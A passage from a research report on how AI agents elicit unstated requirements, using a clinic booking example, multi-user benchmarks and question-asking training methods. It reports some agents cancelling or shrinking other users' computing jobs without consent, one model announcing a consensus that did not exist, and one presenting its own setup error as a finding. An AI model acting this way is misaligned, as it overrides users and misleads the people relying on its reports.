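where *Uᵢ(a)* is how well the action serves user *i*, and *wᵢ* is how much that user counts. The agent must also obey rules about who can overrule whom and who can see which information. With invented scores out of ten, the clinic's choice might look like this:

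| Held back for callers | Doctors | Receptionist | Total, equal weights | Total, doctors count five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 11 | 51 |
| Half | 2 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Four per doctor until noon | 8 | 7 | 15 | 47 |

The compromise wins if both sides count equally, and the doctors' option wins if they count five times as much. The formula can't show which weights the clinic would accept. It also can't produce the compromise, which somebody had to think of before it could go in the table.

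Yang and colleagues set the weights and rules for their tests in advance, so the tests measure whether an agent follows a known policy, which should be easier than settling a real dispute. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy in carrying out instructions fell from 94.2% when users' requests were compatible to 86.8% when they conflicted. GLM-5.3, the best of the 26 models at scheduling meetings, succeeded 80.1% of the time and did worse when participants revealed only part of their availability at first. In one case, Llama 3 70B, a much older model, announced a consensus even though a participant had said the time didn't work.

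Confidentiality was another problem. Claude Sonnet 5's score for keeping information from unauthorised users fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of conversation. The clinic's manager might tell an agent in private that a doctor is leaving, and the agent would need to keep that secret through weeks of conversations with the doctor's colleagues.

*Harness-MU* (2026) also assigns each user a fixed level of authority and weights their interests by it. At the clinic, this would probably give the senior doctor the most say over phone bookings, although the receptionist knows far more about them. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the fixed hierarchy in their tests as a recommendation, and say that users should be able to contest an agent's decision.

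### One agent for everyone or one each

Each person could instead have their own agent, much as departments send representatives to a meeting. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent serving everyone, across 77 simulated scenarios. In one set, researchers' agents share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers' agents compete to get changes into a software release before a deadline. In a third, an agent at a fully booked clinic has to fit in an urgent patient and find a new time for whoever loses their appointment. The table shows results for agents that could message one another.

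| Share of the best possible result | Opus 5, one for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth set, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request, such as paying more than an even share so that others could pay less. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. The agent that placed the team's order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before receiving the message. When the researchers reran failed orders with Opus 5 and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% honoured the request, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block.

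At the clinic, some patients' details arrived in several calls. When Opus 5's teams failed to book these patients properly, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases, so a lack of information was often not the problem. The agents tended to offer a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call raised the teams' success rate to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. The researchers tested these instructions on teams, so a single agent might also have improved with them. Still, the result suggests that separate agents can work well if they have clear procedures.

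These scores don't show that the users would have accepted the outcome. In the computing scenarios, the researchers decided what each job was worth, and no user agreed to give way. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such changes usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an efficient result can include a dispute that somebody lost without being consulted.

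For a commission like the clinic's, the evidence favours one agent that hears from everyone over several agents that bargain among themselves. The agent can find the disputes and draft options for resolving them, but the staff should see the disputes and choose how to settle them.

### Simulated stakeholders

Because real stakeholders are busy and hard to gather, some researchers have language models play them. *Elicitron* (Ataei, Cheong and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to look for "latent needs", which users don't express and designers don't expect. Such needs overlap with tacit and unformed requirements.

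Elicitron has the model invent a varied set of users. Each simulated user then imagines using the product and describes what they do, what they notice and what gives them trouble. The system interviews them about the experience, and a model picks out latent needs from their answers. In a test on tents, a simulated older camper with arthritis struggled with a small zip and asked for larger zips that were easier to grip.

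Elicitron found 8.8 to 10.9 latent needs per simulated user, depending on how Ataei and colleagues created the users. They report that this was higher than the average from a 2007 study, in which researchers interviewed 20 real people after simulating difficulties such as poor eyesight. The 2007 study didn't report how much its results varied, so Ataei and colleagues couldn't test whether the difference was statistically significant.

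A bigger problem is that the interview questions changed. The new questions explicitly asked the simulated users for "any innovative insights", and the people scoring the answers counted innovative insights as latent needs. The higher count may therefore partly reflect the new wording. Nobody checked the needs with real campers, so some may be innovative ideas that no one wants.

Simulated groups can also leave people out. When the model generated each tent user separately, it produced no soldiers, aid workers or field researchers. It included them when it generated the whole list at once, with the earlier users in its context. Groups that are included may still be portrayed poorly. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) cites evidence that language models' personas of people with complex needs often rely on stereotypes.

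Tang, Li and Runkler (2026), in *Agent4RE*, go further and automate both sides of the interview. One agent summarises the client's project idea *I* as *S*. An interviewer agent asks questions, and a stakeholder agent answers them. The relevant steps are

*S = A_O(I)* and *aₜ = A_S(qₜ, S)*

Here *A_O* is the agent that writes the summary, *A_S* is the stakeholder agent, and *aₜ* is the stakeholder agent's answer to question *qₜ*. The client provides nothing after *I*, so every answer must come from the original idea or from the model's existing knowledge of similar projects. At the clinic, the stakeholder agent might well mention a connection to the existing diary, but it would have no information about a doctor leaving.

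Tang and colleagues compared the resulting specifications with 50 written by people for real software projects. With GPT-5, a version that revised its own work scored 3.12 out of 4 from human judges, compared with 2.13 for a simpler prompting method. But it scored lower, 0.319 against 0.378, on one automatic measure of how close the text was in meaning to the human-written specification. Such measures are crude, but this pattern would be expected if the system wrote better documents without learning more about the project. Human feedback raised the judges' score to 3.29, but the people giving feedback could see the original specifications, so they had information that a real client might be unable to put into words.

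### Whether simulated needs count as evidence

A need that a model suggests may be real, so it makes sense to compare simulated answers with people's actual ones. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, did this with 29 design tests that organisations had run with 2,073 people. GPT-4.1 picked the same favourite design as the participants in 53% of 78 tasks and GPT-5.2 in 65%, though the difference between the models could be due to chance. A designer who relied on either model would often have chosen a design other than the participants' favourite. Newer models may do better, and Kuric and colleagues have an interest in the result because they work for UXtweak, a company whose platform runs tests with real users.

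Models can also exaggerate the differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic details of people who had answered large surveys. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. A model simulating the clinic's older patients might likewise show nearly all of them rejecting online booking, which would make the receptionist's case look stronger than it is.

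Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, interviewed homeowners about windows and doors, then built a "digital twin" of each homeowner, a model meant to answer as that person would. The twins predicted reactions to advertisements better than models given only demographics, but they made errors when a question was far from anything the interview had covered. This is a serious weakness for elicitation, because unstated requirements are often about subjects nobody has raised.

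In the same study, AI interviewers uncovered more customer needs than professional human interviewers on an equal budget of about $5,000, mainly because the money covered 139 AI-led interviews with real people but only 24 human-led ones. A company that can't afford many human interviewers may therefore do better to have AI question its customers than to have AI impersonate them.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish between using simulations to decide what to study and using them as findings about people. They accept the first use. For the second, they recommend statistical calibration, which corrects simulated answers with real ones. In its simplest form, the correction is

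*estimate = simulated average + (real average − simulated average for the same people)*

Suppose a model predicts that 40% of the clinic's patients would rather phone than book online. The clinic asks a random sample of 100 patients, and 55% say they would rather phone. The model had predicted 42% for those patients, which is 13 points too low, so the corrected estimate for all patients is 40 + 13 = 53%. Like the calculation of what a clarifying question is worth, this correction works only for possibilities someone has already thought of.

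By this standard, the needs from Elicitron and Agent4RE are hypotheses. They can still be useful. For example, a simulated patient without a smartphone might prompt the designer to ask the receptionist how such patients would get reminders. Simulations can also help her prepare for a meeting, though perhaps not for its difficulties. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), nine of the 21 people who tried a tool for practising interviews worried that it made interviews too easy or left out the awkwardness of real ones. The designer still has to ask the real doctors even if a simulated doctor agrees to hold back four appointments.

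## Whether one-shot generation loses what iteration provides

Suppose the clinic's manager skips the interview, the drafts and the meeting. She types her four stated requirements into an agent one evening and finds a finished booking site in the morning. Someone who thinks this is a mistake could argue as follows:

1. Some of the requirements that decide whether the manager accepts the site are missing from her request.
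2. Many of these come to light only through questions, drafts, critiques or meetings.
3. One-shot generation provides none of these before delivery.
4. The agent can't infer the missing requirements from general knowledge, the clinic's files or its memory of earlier work.

Therefore the site will miss requirements that an exchange with the clinic would have caught.

The argument applies even to an agent that guesses well, because one missed requirement is enough for the manager to refuse the site. The clinic has six unstated requirements, so an agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would meet all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The argument is weaker in its use of "only" and "can't", and in its assumption that an exchange has to come before delivery to be useful.

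### What requests leave out

There is good evidence that missing requirements matter. In SWE-Clar, the test based on freelance software jobs, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6 of 100 projects with no client contact and 75 with complete requirements. But part of this gap comes from the test's design. To run the same checks on every program, the researchers fixed details such as the start command and output format, and agents had to learn some of these from the client. A real client might have accepted a program that started with a different command.

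Some requests also leave out nothing important. When the research institute Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, it dropped basic charts from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one at the first attempt (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch now partly automates making these charts and would gain little from having an agent interview someone about each one.

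The claim that many requirements come to light only through an exchange is harder to support. In the conversations behind SWE-Clar, clients kept revealing requirements well after the start, but they might have been able to write them down earlier. Rogich and Browne's more detailed questions brought out twice as many requirements as plain ones, and a client could answer a similar list alone before writing the request. So the claim is too strong for unspoken requirements. It is more plausible for standards the client can't describe or options she has never considered.

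In Anthropic's data on real Claude Code sessions, people most often interrupted the agent to supply missing context or corrections. This finding doesn't show how often they interrupted, and the missing context may have been a fact about the code rather than a requirement.

### Freelance projects done from a brief alone

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) looks like evidence that agents can increasingly manage without any exchange with the client. It tests agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the brief and the accompanying files and does the work without talking to a client. Three evaluators then compare the result with the professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects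 in which most of the evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the latest scores, which are 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

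Better models account for only part of the rise. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's public leaderboard, gives the original budget as $30 per project. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety raised this to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent to act as a demanding client. This critic opens the files, checks them against the brief and sends the work back until it accepts the result or the money runs out. The Center reports that the critic improves results but doesn't say by how much. Like Blahunka's AI reviewers, the critic can't tell the agent what the real client thinks of the work.

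Mazeika and colleagues also designed the test to leave little for an agent to elicit. They excluded projects that required interaction with a client. The professional who had done each job supplied the brief and the files, and the researchers then asked for anything missing. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that because the tasks in this test and two others are well defined and fairly self-contained, high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession's work from start to finish. Evaluators who imagine a reasonable client also can't know what a particular client forgot to mention.

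Evaluators in the original test rejected work mostly for reasons unrelated to unstated requirements. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems from about 400 evaluations into four groups. They didn't separate missed requirements from poor execution, but their examples allow a rough division.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables | Example | Likely kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes | Mostly execution, perhaps some tacit requirements |
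| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes | Execution, since the brief gave the length |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file | Execution |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each view | Execution |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some work had several problems. They describe models from 2025, and newer models may fail for different reasons. As agents get better at execution, missed requirements could make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

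Some failures are hard to classify. One brief asked for a client's engagement ring to be modelled again with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. The Center's summary of the brief doesn't mention prongs. A jeweller would call this poor workmanship, while the client might not have been able to say what was wrong but could still have rejected the ring.

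Mazeika and colleagues had trouble writing such standards down. They first tried scoring projects with detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy the items on a list and still not be good enough for a professional to deliver. So they asked evaluators for an overall judgement. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, so they could recognise acceptable work much more easily than anyone could specify it. We would expect this if the requirements were tacit, although most of the work in 2025 was bad enough to make agreement easy.

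### Treating the finished product as a draft

One-shot generation has, by definition, no exchange before delivery. But a defender can reply that an exchange afterwards is just as good if a new version is quick to make. For example, the manager could open the site in the morning, ask for a waiting list and have another site by lunchtime. The first site would then have served as a draft, and it may even be a better draft than a sketch, because the receptionist can enter a trial week of bookings.

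People who hire online crowds for small jobs already work this way. Petridis and colleagues describe research in which these people often started with a poor sense of what they needed and rewrote their instructions after seeing workers get the job wrong. Tests with simulated users also suggest that recent agents can often recover from a bad first attempt once told what is wrong. But even if this reply is right, the manager still needs to iterate, and the only dispute is about when she should start.

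The reply also depends on the price of another attempt, which can be high for large projects. Two attempts at the full $150 budget for Fable 5 would cost more than the professional's fee for the median project in the Remote Labor Index. Most attempts should cost less than the full budget, since the Center chose budgets that few projects would use up. Prices are also falling, and Anthropic charges a fifth less per unit of text for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. Attempts can also be slow, as the Center allowed up to 24 hours per project. Petridis and colleagues point out that prompting, looking at the result and prompting again works when results arrive in seconds but becomes impractical when they take hours or days.

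One participant in their study assumed that an AI would "just steamroll right ahead". He told it to report at least once a day on what it had learned, where it was stuck and whether its thinking had changed. Petridis and colleagues suggest that agents could also do a quick test run of the whole job first, to reveal constraints nobody had mentioned. At the clinic, a test run might show within minutes that the diary program can't share its data.

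Sometimes a new version comes too late, even if it is easy to make. If the site goes live overnight and texts 300 patients a reminder that names the diabetes clinic, the manager can change the wording for the next day, but she can't take the messages back. The agent could avoid this by delivering a private draft with sending switched off, which the manager would have to approve before it went live.

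Checking the work can also take more time than producing it. The index's evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes per project to decide whether to accept the agent's work, and they had a professional's version to compare it with, which the manager does not. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered, which the picture was supposed to show, was crude and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed these flaws.

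AI reviewers don't yet remove this burden. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it accepted earlier models' work at the same rate as human evaluators. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a client choose between agents, but it would be a poor guide to whether a particular site is finished.

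Finally, a client may accept what she gets, like a student who is happy with a flat only because she hasn't seen a better one. The clinic's manager might approve a page that tells patients the day is full and never think about a waiting list. It is debatable whether the site has missed a requirement, because she had no view on waiting lists and is willing to pay. But she would have insisted on a waiting list if she had compared drafts with and without one, and she saw only one draft.

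### Guessing unstated requirements

An agent that guesses unstated requirements well has less need to iterate. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet such requirements. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated only ten of the 20. A script or another model checked whether the answers met each requirement.

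The three models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its answers. Accuracy was 22.6 percentage points lower on average when the prompt left out a requirement.

| Kind of requirement | Reliably met when unstated |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| Format, such as starting with a summary | 70.7% |
| Conditional, such as warning about the weather | 22.9% |
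| Taken from developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |

Models are good at guessing what nearly everyone wants and worse at guessing what matters only in certain circumstances. For example, a traveller needs a reminder about visas only when going abroad. The last row suggests that many of the instructions developers write cover things a model would do anyway. An inexperienced client may likewise list obvious features and leave out the unusual ones.

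The 41.1% figure may be too low for someone who needs just one good answer, because a requirement that a model met 90% of the time counted as a failure. It may also be too high, because GPT-4o proposed many of the requirements, and a model is more likely to satisfy a requirement that a model would think of. People removed overly specific requirements and kept those that at least one of three annotators considered important, so the clinic's rule about spacing out patients probably would not have been included.

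The models are also old. The reasoning model o3-mini guessed about a fifth more of the requirements than Llama did, so current models may well do better still. In the more recent SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 41% on questions about what the client wanted when it had only the request and the project files. This is close to Yang's figure only by coincidence, since the two tests measure different things. Partial understanding didn't help much, because a project had about five such requirements and failed if the software broke any of them.

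Yang and colleagues also found that models' guesses about unstated requirements are unstable. How often a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated. When a prompt left a requirement out, 5.9% of model updates reduced accuracy on it by more than 20 percentage points, nearly twice the share for stated requirements. After an update between May and August 2024, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim.

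This weakens the case for regenerating a finished product until it is right. Suppose the first site happens to leave the reason for the visit out of its reminders. The manager doesn't notice, because nothing is wrong. She adds a sentence about waiting lists to her request and has the agent rebuild the site. This time the reminders name the diabetes clinic. Asking the agent to change the existing site would be safer, because the agent would have less reason to touch the reminders.

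Writing down everything she can think of doesn't solve the problem either. In Yang's tests, accuracy fell by as much as 19% as prompts stated more requirements, especially with the smaller model. Yang and colleagues got better results by testing which requirements a model already meets and stating only the others. This raised accuracy by 4.8% on average, and one version of the method shortened the prompts by 43%. But someone has to know the requirements before testing them, so the method is more useful to a developer who already has a list than to a client who doesn't.

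### Files and memory

An agent can infer some requirements from a client's files. The clinic's calendar shows which diary program reception uses, so nobody has to mention it. Patterns in a client's past decisions are harder to pick up. In Epoch's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of the institute's graphic style and still produced a chart cluttered with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. Hong and colleagues report that models generally did worse on tasks that required learning from examples or using judgement than on clearly defined ones.

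The best models in that test, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees, but Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the employee standard. Some failures were plainly execution errors. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing, and then reported this as a finding about the models. The cluttered chart looks more like a missed tacit requirement. If a model can miss a visual style with the examples in front of it, it could also miss the receptionist's habit of keeping certain patients apart, even with six months of old diaries.

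Memory helps most with requirements that somebody has already stated. In long sessions, agents have often had to compress earlier work into a summary, which can drop details. An experimental feature in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search its earlier messages for requirements the notes omit. This should reduce one common failure in long conversations, in which an agent receives a requirement and never acts on it, but the feature can't retrieve requirements the client never stated.

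Past jobs for the same client can reveal more about what the client wants. Buddy, which drew on users' earlier conversations, asked far fewer questions than Claude Code, so a history can replace some questions. If the clinic's agent had built a newsletter page last year, and the manager had made it remove health details from the confirmation email, the agent would have good reason to leave them out of the reminders too.

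But preferences from one job don't always carry over to another, and a history is out of date as soon as something changes, such as a doctor deciding to leave. If all the earlier conversations were with the manager, an agent that remembers them well will get better at predicting her views but not the receptionist's. Personalisation could then make a dispute harder to notice, because the manager would be pleased with the result.

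### What each step contributes

One-shot generation affects some elicitation functions more than others. In the table, "loses" means the function is no longer performed before delivery, and "weakens" means the request, the files or a good guess can still partly fulfill it.

| Elicitation function | Step that serves it | Effect of one-shot generation | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the client choose between conflicting aims | Writing the brief | Keeps it, if the client writes a careful request | A request that ranks budget, deadline and features |
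| Reminding the client of what they already know | Interview | Weakens it | A list of questions to answer first, and access to files |
| Exposing a standard the client can't describe | Draft or prototype | Loses it | Examples of work the client has accepted and rejected |
| Leading the client to form a view on a new option | Comparing drafts, or an explanation | Loses it | Several versions delivered together, with the differences explained |
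| Learning why something is wrong, so that the lesson applies elsewhere | Critique | Loses it | An AI critic, which knows only the brief |
| Finding out that people disagree | Separate interviews or a meeting | Weakens it | A request to which each person adds their own conditions |
| Settling a disagreement | Meeting | Loses it | A rule in the request about who decides |

A good agent working overnight could still get much of the clinic's site right. It would find the diary program in the clinic's files. Without knowing that a doctor is leaving, it might add a setting for removing staff, because most booking sites have one. It could also include a waiting list, since those are common. Many designers would leave medical details out of a text message, and a well-informed agent might do the same. The manager would then have four of her six unstated requirements met without answering a question,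 but she couldn't count on getting the same four if the agent built the site again.

The other two depend on the people at this clinic. The agent would fill the first free appointment, because that is how most booking sites work and how the receptionist says she works. Unless the manager asked for something else, it would also make every appointment bookable online, as the doctors want, without anyone having asked the receptionist. The manager could click through the whole site that morning and find nothing wrong. The spacing problem would appear on the first busy Tuesday, and the dispute would start when an older patient phoned at half past eight and the receptionist had no appointments left. By then the diary would be full of bookings, and any change to the rules would mean ringing patients to move their appointments.

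## Training agents to elicit preferences

The clinic's agent could have asked about phone bookings before it built the site. Agents often don't ask even when they are free to, and one likely reason is how developers train them.

### Why a question scores badly

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, receives a score for each one, and becomes more likely to write replies like those that scored well. In the best-known version, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer and then supplies the scores. The reward model usually judges one reply at a time. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that this encourages models to answer immediately instead of finding out what the user wants.

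Suppose the clinic's manager asks for a booking page. The model can guess that patients choose their doctor and build the page straight away, or it can ask her first. A rater who sees only the reply might give the page 8 out of 10 and the question 3. If the rater scores the finished job instead, a page that is right the first time might get 10, a page she had to have corrected 4, and a page built after she answered a question 9, because answering takes some of her time.

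| | Reply alone | Whole job, guess right 60% of the time | Whole job, guess right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build at once | 8 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 |
| Ask first | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Scoring the reply alone always favours building. Scoring the whole job favours asking unless the guess is right more than five times in six.

The same thing happened in one of Wu, Galley and colleagues' tests, in which a simulated user wanted a program to split a text file into words. One reply was code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply asked about details such as which word-splitting tool to use. A model that judged helpfulness rated the code higher. When the researchers simulated the next two or three turns, the question scored much higher, because the answers led to a correct program.

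### Scoring the whole conversation

CollabLLM trains a model on scores of this second kind. The reward for a reply *m* is

*MR(m) = E[R(conversation so far + m + simulated continuation)]*

where *E* is the average over several possible continuations. The score for a whole conversation is

*R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement*

A conversation loses points for its length in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The token count stands in for the user's effort in reading and typing. For programming and mathematics, the researchers set the penalty per token, *λ*, at 0.0005, so a conversation of 2,000 tokens loses a full point, as much as a perfect solution earns. The penalty does not increase beyond that length. Another model rates how engaging the conversation was.

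To produce training examples, the system repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several possible replies to the user's latest message.
2. For each reply, the model and a simulated user continue the conversation for up to two more turns. They do this three times, and the system averages the scores.
3. The system marks a high-scoring reply as chosen and a low-scoring one as rejected.
4. It adds the chosen reply and the simulated user's response to the conversation, then starts again.

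Training then makes the model more likely to write the chosen replies than the rejected ones. In some versions, the model keeps generating new conversations as it improves. Looking only two turns ahead saves computing time, but a question gets little credit if its benefit appears later.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. One trained version raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 12.5% to 16.5% and the share of programming tests passed from 11% to 13%. The researchers report an average improvement of 18.5% across three tasks, but this is a relative gain over low starting scores.

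The study with real users is more encouraging. In it, 201 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the original model, the prompted model or CollabLLM. 57% of CollabLLM users rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39% of the original model's users, and they finished about 10% faster than that group. One praised CollabLLM for "asking questions and making you think of things you never thought of". However, everyone had to answer at least six questions about their plans before using the assistant, so the researchers had already elicited some of their preferences.

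The trained model also asked for clarification when it didn't need to. On a set of reading questions it hadn't trained on, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

### Giving credit to the right question

When a ten-turn conversation ends well, it is hard to tell which turns helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses it by judging each turn separately. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares several simpler ways of dividing credit among turns. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what to reward, with a method called PPP, for productivity, proactivity and personalisation.

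| Method | What earns reward | How credit reaches a turn | Gain with simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET-RL | Passing hidden tests, or matching a reference web page | A critic that knows the solution scores each turn | Programming success rose from 22% to 40% |
| UserRL | Progress in games and tasks, with early progress worth more | In the best version, all turns get equal credit | Average score of 0.57, compared with 0.51 when speed didn't count |
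| PPP | Success, easy questions and following the user's preferences | All turns share one score | Score for finding the code to change rose from 39 to 56 |

SWEET-RL's critic is a second model that helps only during training. It sees the reference solution, *c*, which the agent never sees. The researchers give the critic pairs of conversations about the same task, one more successful than the other, and train it to reduce

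*−log σ(β Σ A(turns of the better one) − β Σ A(turns of the worse one))*

*A* is the critic's score for a turn, *β* is a constant, and *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression shrinks as the better conversation's total rises relative to the worse one's. After training on many pairs, the critic can score single turns. The agent then writes 16 possible messages for each turn, the critic ranks them, and training favours messages from the top half over those from the bottom half.

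The critic depends heavily on seeing the solution. When the critic couldn't see it, the trained agent succeeded on 31% of programming tasks, less than the 34% from a method that had no critic. Knowing the solution lets the critic recognise a question about a missing detail. But this means every training task needs a finished solution, which doesn't exist when a client is still deciding what she wants.

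UserRL uses a common training method called GRPO, in which the agent attempts the same task several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the group's average. Its tasks include booking travel and guessing what the user is thinking of. The researchers first tried rewarding only the turns that made measurable progress, and training collapsed. In the guessing game, for example, a good question earns nothing itself but narrows down the possibilities. It worked better to give every turn equal credit and to score the whole conversation as

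*R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …*

where *r* is the progress made in each turn and *γ* is at most 1, so that progress is worth more if it comes sooner. More elaborate ways of dividing the credit brought no further improvement. Equal credit doesn't identify the useful question, however. It rewards the pointless questions in a successful conversation just as much.

PPP adds up three rewards. The first is for completing the task. The second is for asking easy questions. The agent gains 0.05 if every question was easy for the user, but loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that requires work, such as searching through code. The third is for following the user's stated preferences about being asked questions. An agent rewarded only for completing the task found the right code just as well, but its question-quality score ended slightly below where it started, and its score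 for following preferences fell from 69 to 57. So scoring the whole conversation isn't enough if the score leaves out the user's effort.

PPP penalizes unanswerable questions, including some that could help elicit preferences. It counts a question as easy if the answer is in the full task description, which the simulated user can see. When a question goes beyond that description, the simulated user says it doesn't know, and the agent loses 0.1. If the clinic's agent asked about a waiting list, the manager might well say she didn't know, because she had never thought about it. The agent would be penalized for this question, although it could be the first step towards a requirement.

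Sun and colleagues also had 33 programmers use three agents in 300 sessions. The PPP agent asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with about 35% for the other two. Users thought the PPP agent asked roughly the right number of questions 79% of the time. They rated it 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. But it resolved hardly any more problems than before training (71% compared with 70%). Some users complained that its questions were generic or excessive, or that it kept repeating itself when they didn't have a detail it asked for. The programmers could look up the full problem description and the correct fix, which real clients can't do.

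### Training for incomplete answers

A more recent method, STAGPO, deals with users who leave things out. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid from the agent up to 40% of the sentences in a simulated user's messages. Every agent they tested performed worse. Ordinary GRPO training with these gaps didn't reliably help agents cope with them, and neither did telling the agent that messages might be incomplete. With that warning, the agent asked questions about five times as often after a gap, but its success rate barely changed.

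STAGPO has the agent write down three things before each turn: what the task needs from the user, what is still missing, and what it has tried so far. The training system uses these notes to find moments in different attempts when the agent was in the same situation. In two attempts at booking a restaurant, for example, the agent might know the area but not the number of people. In one attempt it asks, and in the other it searches anyway and fails. The credit for a turn is

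*A = A(whole attempt) + A(this turn)*

The first part is ordinary GRPO. The second compares the outcome after this turn with the average outcome from the same situation, so the question gets more credit than the failed search.

The table shows success rates for agents trained and tested with 40% of sentences hidden. The two sizes are the two- and four-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5.

| Method | Bookings, 2B | Bookings, 4B | Shop customer service, 2B | Shop customer service, 4B |
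|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.0% | 74.8% | 24.0% | 39.2% |
| UserRL's credit scheme | 57.9% | 59.1% | 28.1% | 40.1% |
| InfoPO, another 2026 method | 74.0% | 77.9% | 30.2% | 40.7% |
| STAGPO | 76.8% | 81.5% | 40.6% | 42.7% |

STAGPO came first in every column, but three runs of one training set-up differed by up to 6.1 points, so some of the smaller leads may be due to chance. Bao and colleagues also tested a narrow kind of gap, in which the simulated users had said everything necessary and the agent only had to notice what was lost in transmission. The clinic's manager, by contrast, never mentioned the diary program.

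Another way to find useful questions is to measure what their answers add. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question according to how much information the answer gives a fixed reference model. The reward therefore depends on the simulated user as well as the question, and if the simulator's answers don't match the user's intent, an agent could learn that good questions are useless. When researchers checked eight cases by hand, a simulator with seven billion parameters gave answers consistent with the user's intent in all eight, but one with three billion did so in only one.

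### The assistance-game view

These methods resemble an older idea called an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues described in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine work together and share one reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. If *θ* is what the person wants, both try to maximise

*E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ)]*

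Here *sₜ* is the state of the work at time *t*, *hₜ* is what the person does and *aₜ* is what the machine does. The machine starts with a belief *b(θ)* about what the person wants and updates it after each thing they do:

*b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(h | s, θ)*

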